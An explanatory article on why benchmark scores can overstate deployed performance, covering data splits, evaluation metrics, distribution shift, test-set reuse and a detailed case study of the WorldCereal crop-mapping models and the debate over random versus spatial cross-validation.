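# Why benchmark scores can overstate how well a model works in use: new places, later years and random test splits

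## What a test score measures and when it stops applying

A machine-learning model learns a task from labelled examples, such as satellite images of fields paired with the crop that grew there, or medical scans paired with a diagnosis. To test the model, its developers hold back some of the examples, run the model on them and count how often it gets the answer right. That count, or a measure based on it, is the score in a paper's abstract or on a public leaderboard. People then use the model for other places or times, such as a country where nobody collected labels or the year after the labels stop. The model can do much worse there than it did on the held-back examples. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and about which test would give a better estimate. The debate is most developed in satellite mapping, where every example has a place and a date, but similar debates exist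 in driving, medicine, software and language models.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) traces the whole practice of benchmarking to one trick, splitting the data into training and test sets.

### Splitting the data

Developers usually split their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers then use the validation set to choose among variants of the model, and they are supposed to leave the test set alone until they measure the final score. They need a separate test set because the variant that scores best on the validation set has often done so partly by luck, so its validation score is a poor guide to how it will perform on new data.

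A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, whatever their place or date. Scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to the Python library, gives an example with measurements of 150 iris flowers. A model trained on 90 of them classifies 96% of the other 60 correctly. With so few flowers, a different split could give a different score, so developers usually use cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, or folds, train k times with a different fold left out for testing each time, and average the k scores. Five folds of the iris data give scores between 0.96 and 1, with an average of 0.98. Cross-validation replaces the validation set, and developers should still keep a separate test set for the final evaluation, but papers with little data often report the cross-validated score as the result.

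These procedures assume that the examples are independent and all come from the same process. According to the same guide, this assumption "rarely holds in practice".

### The scores themselves

Suppose a test set has 1,000 fields, 100 of them vineyards, and a model sorts them as follows.

| What grows there | Model answers "vineyard" | Model answers "other crop" |
|---|---|---|
| Vineyard | 60 | 40 |
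| Other crop | 20 | 880 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, (60 + 880) / 1,000 = 0.94. That sounds better than it is, since a model that answered "other crop" every time would reach 0.90 without finding a single vineyard. Precision is the share of the model's vineyard answers that are right, 60 / 80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the real vineyards that it finds, 60 / 100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

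2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the true positives (60), FP the false positives (20) and FN the false negatives (40). For vineyards that gives 120 / 180 = 0.67. The same sum with "other crop" as the class of interest gives 0.97. Macro F1 averages the classes with equal weight, so here it is 0.82, and the lazy model that never finds a vineyard gets 0.47.

When the answer is a quantity, such as a crop yield, the usual scores are RMSE and R-squared. RMSE (root mean square error) is the square root of the average squared error, in the units of the thing itself. R-squared compares the model with a flat guess:

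R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their own mean)

A perfect model gets an R-squared of 1, and a model that always predicts the average gets 0. As scikit-learn's *r2_score* notes, the score can be negative because a model can be arbitrarily worse than that. An ordinary linear regression can't score below zero on the data it was fitted to, because its fit is at least as good as always predicting the average, but it can on new data. Suppose three fields in a new region yield 6, 7 and 8 tonnes per hectare, and a model from a drier region predicts 4, 5 and 6. The model ranks the fields perfectly and its RMSE is 2 tonnes per hectare. But its squared errors sum to 12, while the squared deviations from the new region's mean sum to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 12/2 = −5, and predicting the region's average yield for every field would have been more accurate.

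### Two populations

Write P for the source population, meaning whatever process produced the labelled data, and Q for the population on which people will use the model. (The letters follow *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025).) Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when model f receives input x and the true answer is y. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. There are then two expected losses:

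L(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from P

L(Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from Q

The user cares about L(Q). What the developer computes is an average over n test examples:

L(test) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If the test examples come from P and played no part in building the model, each of the n terms has expected value L(P), and so does their average, L(test). *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, calls this an unbiased estimate, which is sometimes too big and sometimes too small but right on average. L(test) does not depend on Q, so it stays the same even if Q changes to data from another continent or decade.

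F1 and R-squared have the same limitation, even though they are not simple averages of losses. An F1 score is calculated from the frequencies of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and a test set from P estimates those frequencies only for P.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of work that bounds the target error by the source error plus a measure of how far apart the two populations are. These bounds help only someone who knows something about Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier with a perfect score on P then gets every example in Q wrong, and unlabelled pictures would not reveal this. A labelled probability sample of the target area would estimate L(Q)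 directly. Without labels from Q, any claim about L(Q) needs an assumption that ties Q to P.

P is also easy to misidentify. For a dataset called "crops of Kenya", P is the places the field team visited, which tend to be larger parcels near a road, and not the whole country.

### Four parts of the gap

When a deployed model does worse than its reported score, several things may have gone wrong at once. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated three of them: tuning to the test set, a difference between the two populations, and chance. Data with places, dates or repeated subjects call for a fourth, dependence between training and test examples. In the notation above,

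L(Q) − L(test) = [L(Q) − L(P)] + dependence + selection + noise

where the last three terms add up to L(P) − L(test). A single score does not reveal how large each term is.

Dependence between examples is easiest to see in medicine. If a hospital dataset has several scans per patient and the scans are split at random, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. A flexible model can then score well by learning features specific to that patient, which don't help it with new patients. The standard fix is to split by patient, so that all of a patient's scans go into the same set. Data from neighbouring farm fields can leak answers from the training set to the test set in much the same way.

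The difference between P and Q is a separate fault from dependence between neighbours, and fixing the dependence need not fix it. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, using five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel for subsidy purposes, so the true performance over the whole region is known. They imitated field teams by drawing 1,000 labelled parcels at a time with a preference for features such as large parcels, low ground or gentle slopes, then compared the cross-validated macro F1 with the true value. When every parcel had the same chance of selection, the two agreed to within 0.01. When the draw favoured large parcels in Goriška, Slovenia, random cross-validation gave a score 0.20 too high. Assigning whole 5 km blocks to training or test deals with dependence between neighbours, but in a fresh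 set of runs there it reduced the overestimate only from 0.19 to 0.18. In Bouches-du-Rhône in southern France, where the draw favoured a single pilot area, blocks reduced the overestimate from 0.11 to 0.03.

These figures are at the upper end because the team picked regions where it expected large gaps. In Osnabrück, Germany, no collection habit produced a gap above about 0.03. A collection habit can also make the score too low. Roadside sampling did so slightly in Hérault, but it made almost no difference in most regions.

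Using a test set more than once to choose between models can inflate the score, an effect called selection. Google explained in a post on reusing holdout data that when a team changes its model after seeing a holdout score, the model comes to depend on that data, and its leaderboard score can then keep rising while its true performance does not. This can happen without bad faith. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and each is tested on 400 examples, their scores will vary by chance with a standard error of 0.02. The best of the 20 will then score about 0.84 on average, provided the models' errors are unrelated. The Edinburgh notes describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, who knew about this risk and still fell from second place on the public leaderboard to below one of the organisers' own baselines when a second test set decided the final ranking.

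The remaining error is noise, which shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 examples, the 95% interval around an accuracy is at most about one percentage point either way. With 400 examples and an accuracy of 0.80, it is about four points either way. These figures assume independent examples, so they would understate the noise in a test set of 400 pixels from ten fields, which carries far less information than one of 400 separate fields.

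Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Noise is far too small to explain these drops. Heavy tuning to the original test sets is also an unlikely cause, because later models, which had the most opportunity for it, tended to lose less. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images. So a difference between populations lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten points, even though the researchers had tried to avoid any difference.

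### Three kinds of shift

A difference between P and Q is called distribution shift, and it can take three basic forms. Any joint distribution of inputs x and answers y can be written as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines each form by which factor in one of these products changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. When a satellite model is used in another climate zone, its inputs include landscapes that were rare or absent in training. Inputs can also change over time. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller whose inputs are the numbers of vehicles in each lane. As traffic volume changes, those counts drift away from the ones in training.

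Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the members of each class look the same. Vineyards are 26% of the crop parcels in Goriška, and a model trained there might be used in a region where hardly anyone grows vines. Class proportions can also change over time. *Learning crop type mapping from regional label proportions* (2022) describes Campo Verde in Brazil, where soybean was the main crop from October 2015 to February 2016, and then cotton and maize replaced it.

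This kind of shift can lower some metrics while raising others. If vineyards in the table fell from 100 fields in 1,000 to 20, and the model recognised each class as well as before, it would find 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 980. Recall would stay at 0.60. Precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.35 and macro F1 from 0.82 to 0.71, but accuracy would rise from 0.94 to 0.97.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right translation of the same sentence depends on where the reader lives. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness change over the years, so the correct label for the same symptoms changes too. Often, though, the relation changes because of something missing from the model's inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues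 that this makes concept shift prevalent in tabular data, whereas covariate shift is more common in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently. Crop mapping plausibly has both kinds of shift. A field that is green in March may be wheat in one district and a different crop in another, if planting dates differ and aren't among the model's inputs.

The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes point out that the form of a shift is mostly separate from whether it comes from a change of place or time. A new year can bring any of the three forms, or all of them together. The form does affect the remedy. Under pure covariate shift, a developer can give more weight to the labelled examples that resemble Q, provided every kind of input in Q had some chance of appearing in P. Under severe concept shift, a developer can do little except collect new labels.

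### Near and far

Nearby places tend to resemble each other more than distant ones do, which is called spatial autocorrelation. In *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, Rolf (2023) writes it as E[Z(i) · Z(j)] / (σᵢσⱼ), where Z is a quantity such as tree height, measured as a deviation from its average, and σᵢ and σⱼ are its standard deviations at places i and j. This is the correlation between the values at the two places, and we expect it to be positive when they are close together. Temporal autocorrelation is the same idea applied to time. For example, this year's fields look more like last year's than like those of twenty years ago.

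Autocorrelation can help or mislead, depending on whether the model is used to interpolate or extrapolate. A model interpolates when it fills in missing values inside the area that the labels cover, and extrapolates when it predicts outside that area. *Spatial cross-validation for GeoAI*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues, compares random cross-validation with four spatial versions in two cities. For domestic violence rates in Chicago, R-squared was 0.60 with random folds and between 0.54 and 0.57 with spatial ones. For obesity in New York, it was 0.87 with random folds and 0.66 when one borough at a time was left out. Someone filling in missing neighbourhoods across New York can reasonably expect a score near 0.87, because those neighbourhoods will also have labelled neighbours, but someone using the model in another city should not. Even 0.66 is only an indirect estimate for another city, since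 every borough left out was still part of New York.

The same distinction applies to time. Mapping an unlabelled year between two labelled ones is interpolation, and mapping next year is extrapolation. Distance in space or time is only a rough guide to how familiar the conditions will be to a model, because they can differ from those in the training data even within the same region. In one of the simulated campaigns by Zaytar and colleagues, in Vaucluse in southern France, the labels came mostly from low-lying parcels. Random cross-validation gave a macro F1 of 0.90, but the true figure for the whole region, including hillsides, was 0.77.

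## A crop-mapping model tested on random samples, unseen countries and an unseen year

WorldCereal is a free crop-mapping service that the European Space Agency has funded since 2020. It turns satellite images into maps, at 10-metre resolution, of temporary crops such as wheat and maize, which farmers sow again after each harvest. People can use its ready-made global maps or add their own labels and train a model for their region. NASA Harvest, NASA's agriculture and food consortium, gives the example of a ministry that needs to know how many farmers plant drought-tolerant sorghum, which official statistics often include in a broader category. According to *WorldCereal* (2025), a status page from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), the global maps should help most in countries with no agricultural monitoring system of their own. Many of those countries also have few labelled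 fields.

*Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tested a new model for the service. They had about 1.3 million points labelled as cropland or not, 26% of them cropland, from 121 sources in 176 countries. The United States, Spain and Belgium supplied 40% of the points. Only 255,000 points also had a crop type, and those came even more heavily from the United States and a few European countries. All the labels dated from 2017 to 2021, but the team wanted maps of the whole world for 2024 or 2025. So P was mostly well-documented farmland in past years, while Q included places with hardly any labels, in years with none.

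### Splits and models

The team trained and scored the models on three splits, which tested them on random samples, unseen countries and an unseen year. The random split held out 20% of the points, although the published counts for crop types are 254,000 training points and 19,600 validation points, so the held-out share there is closer to 7%. The temporal split left all 2021 labels out of training and used them for testing.

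The geographic split held out whole countries. For cropland, these were Spain, Latvia, Argentina, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, a deliberate mix of easy and hard cases. For crop types, the study's text lists Spain, Latvia, Austria, Brazil, Tanzania, Ethiopia, Madagascar, Mozambique, Morocco and Indonesia. The per-country results omit Latvia, Tanzania and Indonesia but include Italy and Greece, which may be among the "several smaller-label European countries" mentioned in an appendix. Indonesia was the only Asian country on the list, so there is no published crop-type score for any country in Asia.

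The team tested Presto, a foundation model, which means that its developers pretrained it on a large general dataset so that other people could adapt it to particular tasks. That dataset consists of unlabelled records of single pixels over time, combining radar and optical images with elevation and weather. The team then fine-tuned Presto by continuing its training on their own labelled points. They chose it partly because it is small, since WorldCereal's users have to retrain models without a graphics processor. Presto needs about 38 million multiply-add operations to process a year of monthly data on one pixel, while AnySat, another foundation model, needs 890 million.

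They compared it with several alternatives:

- Presto with an extra round of training on unlabelled data, meant to accustom it to WorldCereal's way of processing images.
- The same network without any pretraining, to isolate what pretraining adds.
- CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on the raw satellite records ("plain CatBoost" below).
- The deployed baseline, which is the CatBoost system WorldCereal already used for cropland. It has a separate model for each continent and uses features that experts designed.

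### Crop types

The models sorted points into eight classes: maize, wheat, barley, soybean, sunflower, rapeseed, millet or sorghum, and everything else. The scores are macro F1.

| Model | Random split | Held-out countries | Held-out 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CatBoost | 0.728 | 0.563 | 0.649 |
| Presto without pretraining | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.646 |
| Fine-tuned Presto | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
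| Presto with extra round | 0.820 | 0.645 | 0.674 |

Every model did much worse outside the random split. Fine-tuned Presto scored 0.809 on the random split, but 0.159 lower in the held-out countries and 0.123 lower in the held-out year. Someone who saw only the random-split score would have expected a much better map of a new country than the model could produce.

Butsko and colleagues conclude that Presto generalises well, and it beat plain CatBoost on all three splits. But from the random split, Presto's score fell about as much as CatBoost's in new countries (0.159 against 0.165) and more in the new year (0.123 against 0.079). The comparison with the unpretrained network supports their conclusion more strongly. Pretraining added 0.027 on the random split, 0.030 in the held-out countries and 0.040 in the held-out year.

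The extra round of training raised the score by 0.011 on the random split and lowered it slightly on the other two. These differences are small and have no error bars, so they may be noise. Some of the larger gains are also uncertain. Fine-tuned Presto's largest improvement over plain CatBoost was for millet and sorghum, where the score rose from 0.415 to 0.530 on the random split, but that class had only about 100 validation points.

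Austria and Spain supplied 55,000 of the roughly 58,000 points in the per-country results for the held-out countries, so the 0.650 mostly measures how well the model works in those two countries. Europe also supplied many of the training labels. Fine-tuned Presto scored 0.605 in Austria, 0.516 in Spain, 0.745 in Brazil (about 900 points) and 0.384 in Morocco (about 200 points). Seven of the nine countries scored below 0.650, presumably because the team pooled the points before averaging over crops, so each crop's score depended mainly on the countries where it was common.

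### Cropland

The F1 scores follow a different pattern for telling cropland from other land, an easier task for which the team had five times as many labels.

| Model | Random split | Held-out countries | Held-out 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed baseline | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Plain CatBoost | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Presto without pretraining | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuned Presto | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
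| Presto with extra round | 0.861 | 0.826 | 0.884 |

Fine-tuned Presto's F1 was only 0.032 lower in the held-out countries than on the random split, and it was 0.025 higher in the unseen year. Plain CatBoost's F1 was 0.046 higher in the unseen year. Having no training labels from a year is unlikely to help a model, so the 2021 test points were probably easier. The three tests use different points, and the labels come from different places in different years. Nigeria and Tanzania, for example, had labels only from 2019 and 2020, and Ethiopia only from 2018 and 2020, so none of these difficult countries appears in the 2021 test. Together they have fewer than 14,000 points, too few to explain the result on their own, but other label sources may also cover only some years. A higher share of cropland among the 2021 points would also tend to raise F1.

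A better test would score the same 2021 points with two models, one trained on other labels from 2021 and one trained without any. The difference would measure the effect of the missing year. Butsko and colleagues report no such comparison for either years or countries. The drops in score in the crop-type table therefore don't isolate the effect of missing training data either, since Austrian and Spanish fields may be harder to classify than the average field in the random split. Comparisons between models within a column are more reliable, because all the models are tested on the same points.

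Even in those comparisons, the ranking depends on the test. The deployed baseline beat plain CatBoost by 0.028 on the random split and by 0.033 in the held-out countries, but lost to it by 0.044 in the held-out year, 2021. If 2021 is a fair guide to other years, a team using the random split to choose between these two systems for next year's map would have picked the wrong one. Butsko and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The only difference they describe between the systems is that the baseline used expert-designed features as input, while plain CatBoost used the raw satellite records.

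### Country by country

The cropland scores for individual countries vary far more than the averages. In the table below, the "All cropland" column gives the F1 score a model would get by classifying every point as cropland. This score is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of labels that are cropland.

| Held-out country | Points | Cropland share | All cropland | Deployed baseline | Plain CatBoost | Fine-tuned Presto |
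|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 15,000 | 65% | 0.79 | 0.745 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| Latvia | 69,000 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.851 | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| Nigeria | 5,000 | about 50% | 0.67 | 0.857 | 0.705 | 0.872 |
| Spain | 66,000 | not reported | – | 0.730 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| Ethiopia | 2,000 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.692 | 0.639 | 0.683 |
| Tanzania | 6,700 | 21% | 0.35 | 0.403 | 0.258 | 0.442 |

Fine-tuned Presto had an F1 of 0.910 in Argentina and 0.442 in Tanzania. Part of the gap arises because cropland makes up three times as large a share of the points in Argentina, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the class is common. If Presto's precision and recall in Argentina were both 0.91, and it made errors at the same rate within each class in Tanzania, it would score about 0.72 there. The remaining drop, from 0.72 to 0.44, would reflect worse recognition or worse labels. Butsko and colleagues had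 expected trouble in Tanzania because the boundaries of cropland are less distinct there.

The deployed baseline did worse in Argentina than it would have by marking everything as cropland, as did plain CatBoost and the unpretrained network (0.300) in Tanzania. Spain and Latvia supply more than 80% of the held-out cropland points, so a model could fail badly in Tanzania with little effect on its overall score. Someone planning to map East Africa would learn much more from the last two rows of the table than from the overall 0.829.

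Presto's advantage also varied by country. It beat the deployed baseline by 0.165 in Argentina and 0.015 in Nigeria, but trailed it by 0.009 in Ethiopia.

### Looking at the maps

Butsko and colleagues also compared small patches of the maps by eye, because faults such as visible seams between image tiles may not affect a score. In a cropland patch from Belgium, the pretrained models separated neighbouring fields more cleanly than the others did. In a patch from the United States, the version of Presto with the extra round of training produced a much worse map than the ordinary fine-tuned version, about as poor as plain CatBoost's, although both versions of Presto scored 0.861 on the random split.

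The patches did not test the models on unseen places. All the models that mapped them were trained on the random split, and Belgium and the United States are two of the three countries with the most cropland labels. The team also showed patches from Argentina, which the geographic split held out for cropland, but the models that mapped those patches had trained on Argentine labels. Mapping the same areas with the models from the geographic split would have shown what a map looks like for a country with no training labels.

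### From 2021 to 2025

When the team held out 2021, the models trained on labels from 2017 to 2020, so the test year immediately followed the training years. Maps for 2024 or 2025 come three or four years after the last labels, from 2021. That leaves more time for the weather, farmers' choices and the supply of satellite images to change, and a one-year test can't show whether errors grow with the gap. No split combined a new country with a new year. The test labels for held-out countries came from years the models had seen elsewhere, and the 2021 labels came mostly from countries the models had seen. Mapping Tanzania in 2025 would involve both a new country and a new year, unless someone first collected local labels.

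Accuracy in one held-out year may also differ from accuracy in others. Van Tricht, Degerickx and colleagues (2023), in *WorldCereal*, checked crop maps from the first version of the system against independent data for Ukraine, where they had training labels only for 2018 and 2019. Overall accuracy was 92.5% in 2018, 92.7% in 2019, 85% in 2020 and 93.9% in 2021. They describe this as stable, but a test on 2021 alone would have shown no loss of accuracy in a new year, while a test on 2020 alone would have shown a loss of more than seven points.

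The team later ran an easier test on an unseen year. In *WorldCereal*, a chapter of a UN handbook for statistical offices, Degerickx, Butsko and colleagues trained a Presto-based model on French labels from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. It scored an F1 of 0.82 on the unseen year 2021, compared with 0.83 on the years covered by its training data. This was interpolation, because the training labels came from both before and after 2021, so it is weak evidence about how the model would perform in 2025. The same model scored only 0.65 in Latvia. Adding 500 Latvian samples to its training data raised that to 0.73, and adding 3,000 raised it to 0.79.

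### Checks on the published maps

WorldCereal has published global maps for 2021, made with its older CatBoost system. In October 2025, CEOS said the year for the next set was still undecided. WorldCereal promises in its documentation to publish new maps of cropland and eleven crop types, for a single year, by the end of 2026. The independent checks of global maps therefore tested the older system, in a year for which it had training labels.

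For the 2021 cropland map, Van Tricht and colleagues drew 50,000 random sites from the world's land and had experts label them from detailed imagery. Because this is a probability sample, its results directly estimate accuracy over the whole map. Precision was 88.5% and recall 92.1%, giving an F1 of 0.90, higher than the 0.856 that the deployed baseline later scored on the random split. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the published map had some extra cleaning and the random sites include plenty of desert and forest that are easy to tell from cropland. Still, a random split of the available labels does not necessarily overstate how well a map works across the globe.

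*Comparison and Independent Validation of Global High-resolution Remote Sensing Cropland Extent Products*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues, reports a lower figure for WorldCereal. The team, led from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, collected more than 30,000 samples and compared seven global maps. WorldCereal had the best overall accuracy, 87.24%, but its F1 for cropland was 0.81, with a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94. It wrongly marked 16% of the non-cropland samples as cropland, whereas the rate in the earlier check works out at about 1.5%. The choice of sites probably explains much of this difference, because Hao and colleagues used disagreement between two of the maps to guide their sampling, and maps tend to disagree where the land is hard to classify.

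Both checks showed weaknesses in Africa. Van Tricht and colleagues measured their lowest accuracy there. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, Africa and Oceania were the only continents where another map did better than WorldCereal.

Blasch, Nair and Degerickx tested the newer system in *Mapping minor and mixed crops in Zambia and Zimbabwe*, using labels that field teams collected in 2025. F1 was 0.77 for maize, 0.62 for sorghum, 0.50 for groundnuts and 0.20 for sweet potatoes. Accuracy rose quickly once they added local labels to those from neighbouring countries, but several crops had fewer than 50 samples, and many farmers grow two or more crops in the same field.

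## The case for random test sets

Some statisticians think the only sound way to measure a map's accuracy is to test it at randomly chosen sites, as one team did when it checked WorldCereal's 2021 cropland map at 50,000 sites. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue for this method in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They were responding to several ecologists, including Ploton and colleagues in a study of forest biomass in central Africa, who had argued that a test is invalid when the test points lie close to the training points.

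The statisticians defend random samples of the mapped area. A random split of existing labels is a weaker test, because it randomizes only which labels go into the test set, and the labels may all come from places where they were easy to collect.

### Accuracy as a property of an area

Once a map is finished, each of its N pixels has a predicted class and a true class. Both are fixed, even if nobody knows the true one. Let eᵢ be 1 if the map is right at pixel i and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of the map is then

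A = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

A is the average of eᵢ over all N pixels in one map of one area. Measuring it exactly would mean checking every pixel, so statisticians estimate it from a probability sample, in which every pixel has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In the simplest kind, each draw picks any given pixel with the same chance, 1/N. The expected value of eᵢ for one draw is the sum of (1/N) · eᵢ over all the pixels, which is A. The average of n draws has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. Statisticians call this design-based inference because it relies on how the sample was drawn and needs no assumptions about the landscape.

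Suppose a team draws 400 random points in a district, visits them all and finds that the map is right at 340.

Estimated accuracy = 340 / 400 = 0.85

Standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.018

95% interval = 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or about 0.815 to 0.885

If the team repeated this many times with new random points, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. As Rolf notes, this holds for any prediction model and any distribution of training data, as long as the team collects the sample independently of training. The size of the district hardly matters, because sampling without replacement multiplies the squared standard error by (1 − n/N), which is 0.9996 for a million pixels.

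The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the team knows them. Suppose the map shows cropland on 10% of the district, and the team draws 200 points from that part and 200 from the rest. The map is right at 150 of the first group and 190 of the second, which is again 340 out of 400, or 0.85. Weighting each group by its share of the district gives an accuracy of 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.93 for the whole map. The unweighted figure is lower because the team deliberately sampled the harder part more heavily. This design is called stratified random sampling. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, recommends it as a good general-purpose design.

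### Why autocorrelation does no harm

Nearby pixels resemble each other, but whether 400 test points carry less information than 400 independent ones depends on which random process is assumed to generate the values. Brus, one of the four statisticians, explains this in a textbook chapter, *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*. Brus describes asking students whether two soil measurements taken 20 cm apart are correlated. Most say yes. Brus replies that the question has no answer yet, because a correlation needs two series of numbers and the students have only two numbers. Some random process has to generate the series, and there are two candidates.

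The design-based approach keeps the landscape fixed and repeats the sampling. Brus drew two random points from one simulated landscape 1,000 times. The values at the two points were uncorrelated, even though the landscape had clear spatial structure. The model-based approach keeps the points fixed and uses a statistical model to generate new landscapes. When Brus generated 1,000 landscapes and kept two points fixed 10 m apart, the values at those points were correlated.

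An extreme case shows why the first result holds. Suppose a map is wrong over 15% of its area and all the errors form one block in the east. Each random point has a 15% chance of landing in the block, wherever the other points land, because the team picks each location independently. The number of errors among 400 points therefore follows the same distribution as if the errors were scattered evenly over the map, and the standard error is still 0.018.

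Drawing ten fields at random and checking 40 pixels in each would also give a probability sample, but the team would then need the formula for cluster sampling.

Some textbooks correct for autocorrelation by reducing the sample size. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of points in the sample, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In one of Brus's examples, ten points with an average correlation of 0.135 count as only 4.5 independent points. Brus accepts this correction for estimating the mean of the process that generated the landscape, because one landscape is only one outcome of that process. The correction is wrong for estimating the mean of the landscape itself. Measuring all 100 cells of Brus's simulated landscape gives its mean without error, but the mean of the process remains uncertain. Someone who wants to know the accuracy of an existing map is estimating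 a mean for one actual landscape, so they can use the ordinary formula without this correction.

The ecologists' main worry was that some test points lie close to training points, where a model tends to do better. Suppose 5% of a district lies within a kilometre of a training field. About 5% of test points drawn at random from the whole district will also lie that close, so the score gives these easier places the right weight. Removing them would make the map look less accurate than it is. If the team instead randomly splits labels from a few villages, nearly all the test points will lie within a kilometre of a training field, and the score will be too high because easy places make up far more of the test set than of the district.

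### The Amazon simulation

To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues needed a place where the true error was known everywhere. They took an existing map of forest biomass for a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They argue that the map did not have to be accurate, because the experiment only required a quantity with spatial structure.

They then drew 500 pixels as training points and trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from 28 variables such as climate, relief and soil. Its predictions for the whole rectangle gave the true RMSE. They estimated the same RMSE in four ways:

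- a new random sample of 500 test points;
- random cross-validation on the training points;
- spatial cross-validation, which leaves out one compact area at a time;
- buffered cross-validation, which tests one point at a time on a model trained without any points within 350 km of it.

They repeated all this 500 times for each of three patterns of training points.

| Training points | New random sample | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | Buffered cross-validation |
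|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, randomly placed | Unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Error too high | Error far too high |
| Simple random | Unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Error too high | Error far too high |
| Clustered | Unbiased | Error too low | Error too high | Error far too high |

Random cross-validation was too optimistic when the training points were clustered, as they usually are in practice. Wadoux and colleagues explain that this happened because each test point had training points nearby, while most of the map did not. Even in this case, random cross-validation gave less biased estimates than the two spatial methods.

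The 350 km buffer explains much of the pessimism. With 500 random points in an area this large, a typical pixel lies about 30 km from the nearest training point. Buffered cross-validation tested predictions at more than ten times that distance, and for a test point in the middle of the rectangle it removed about a quarter of the area from training. Wadoux and colleagues chose the distance by the same rule as Ploton and colleagues, setting it slightly beyond the range of autocorrelation, so the result is a fair criticism of that rule but weaker evidence against spatial tests with smaller blocks.

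They also see a contradiction in the aims of spatial cross-validation, which is supposed to keep test points far from training points without forcing the model to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions. A test can't do both in a landscape where conditions change with distance.

The same four statisticians and a fifth author tested more sampling patterns in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). They used maps of forest biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 training points at a time and 100 repetitions of each pattern. When the points were not clustered, random cross-validation came within 10% of the true figures in nearly every repetition, while cross-validation with spatial blocks overstated the error every time.

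When the training points were clustered but still covered the whole area, random cross-validation became too optimistic. Giving more weight to test points in sparsely sampled places reduced this bias, but it remained substantial when 90% of the points came from a tenth of the area. The last pattern copied the locations in the study by Ploton and colleagues, which left most of the map without training points. Random cross-validation was far too optimistic for this pattern, and spatial blocks gave the most accurate estimates.

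This last result weakens the claim in the 2021 title. Spatial cross-validation can be the better choice when labels cover only part of the map and nobody can collect more, although de Bruin and colleagues warn that its estimate is reliable only if the missing areas resemble the blocks left out. The case for a new random sample still holds. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) extended the Amazon simulation in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* to support a different kind of cross-validation, but they agree that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

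### Test patches next to training patches

Some evidence from farmland suggests that having test data right next to training data may matter less than the ecologists feared. *Fields of The World* (Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for training models to find field boundaries in satellite images. It has about 70,000 square image patches, each 1.5 km wide, from 24 countries. The team grouped neighbouring patches into three-by-three blocks and assigned whole blocks at random to training, validation or testing.

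A test patch at the edge of its block can still touch a training patch. If that made the test easier, the model should have scored higher on these patches than on isolated ones. The team compared the two groups in each country using intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model and the labels both mark as field divided by the area that either marks as field. They found no statistically significant difference in any country and concluded that autocorrelation did not affect their test results.

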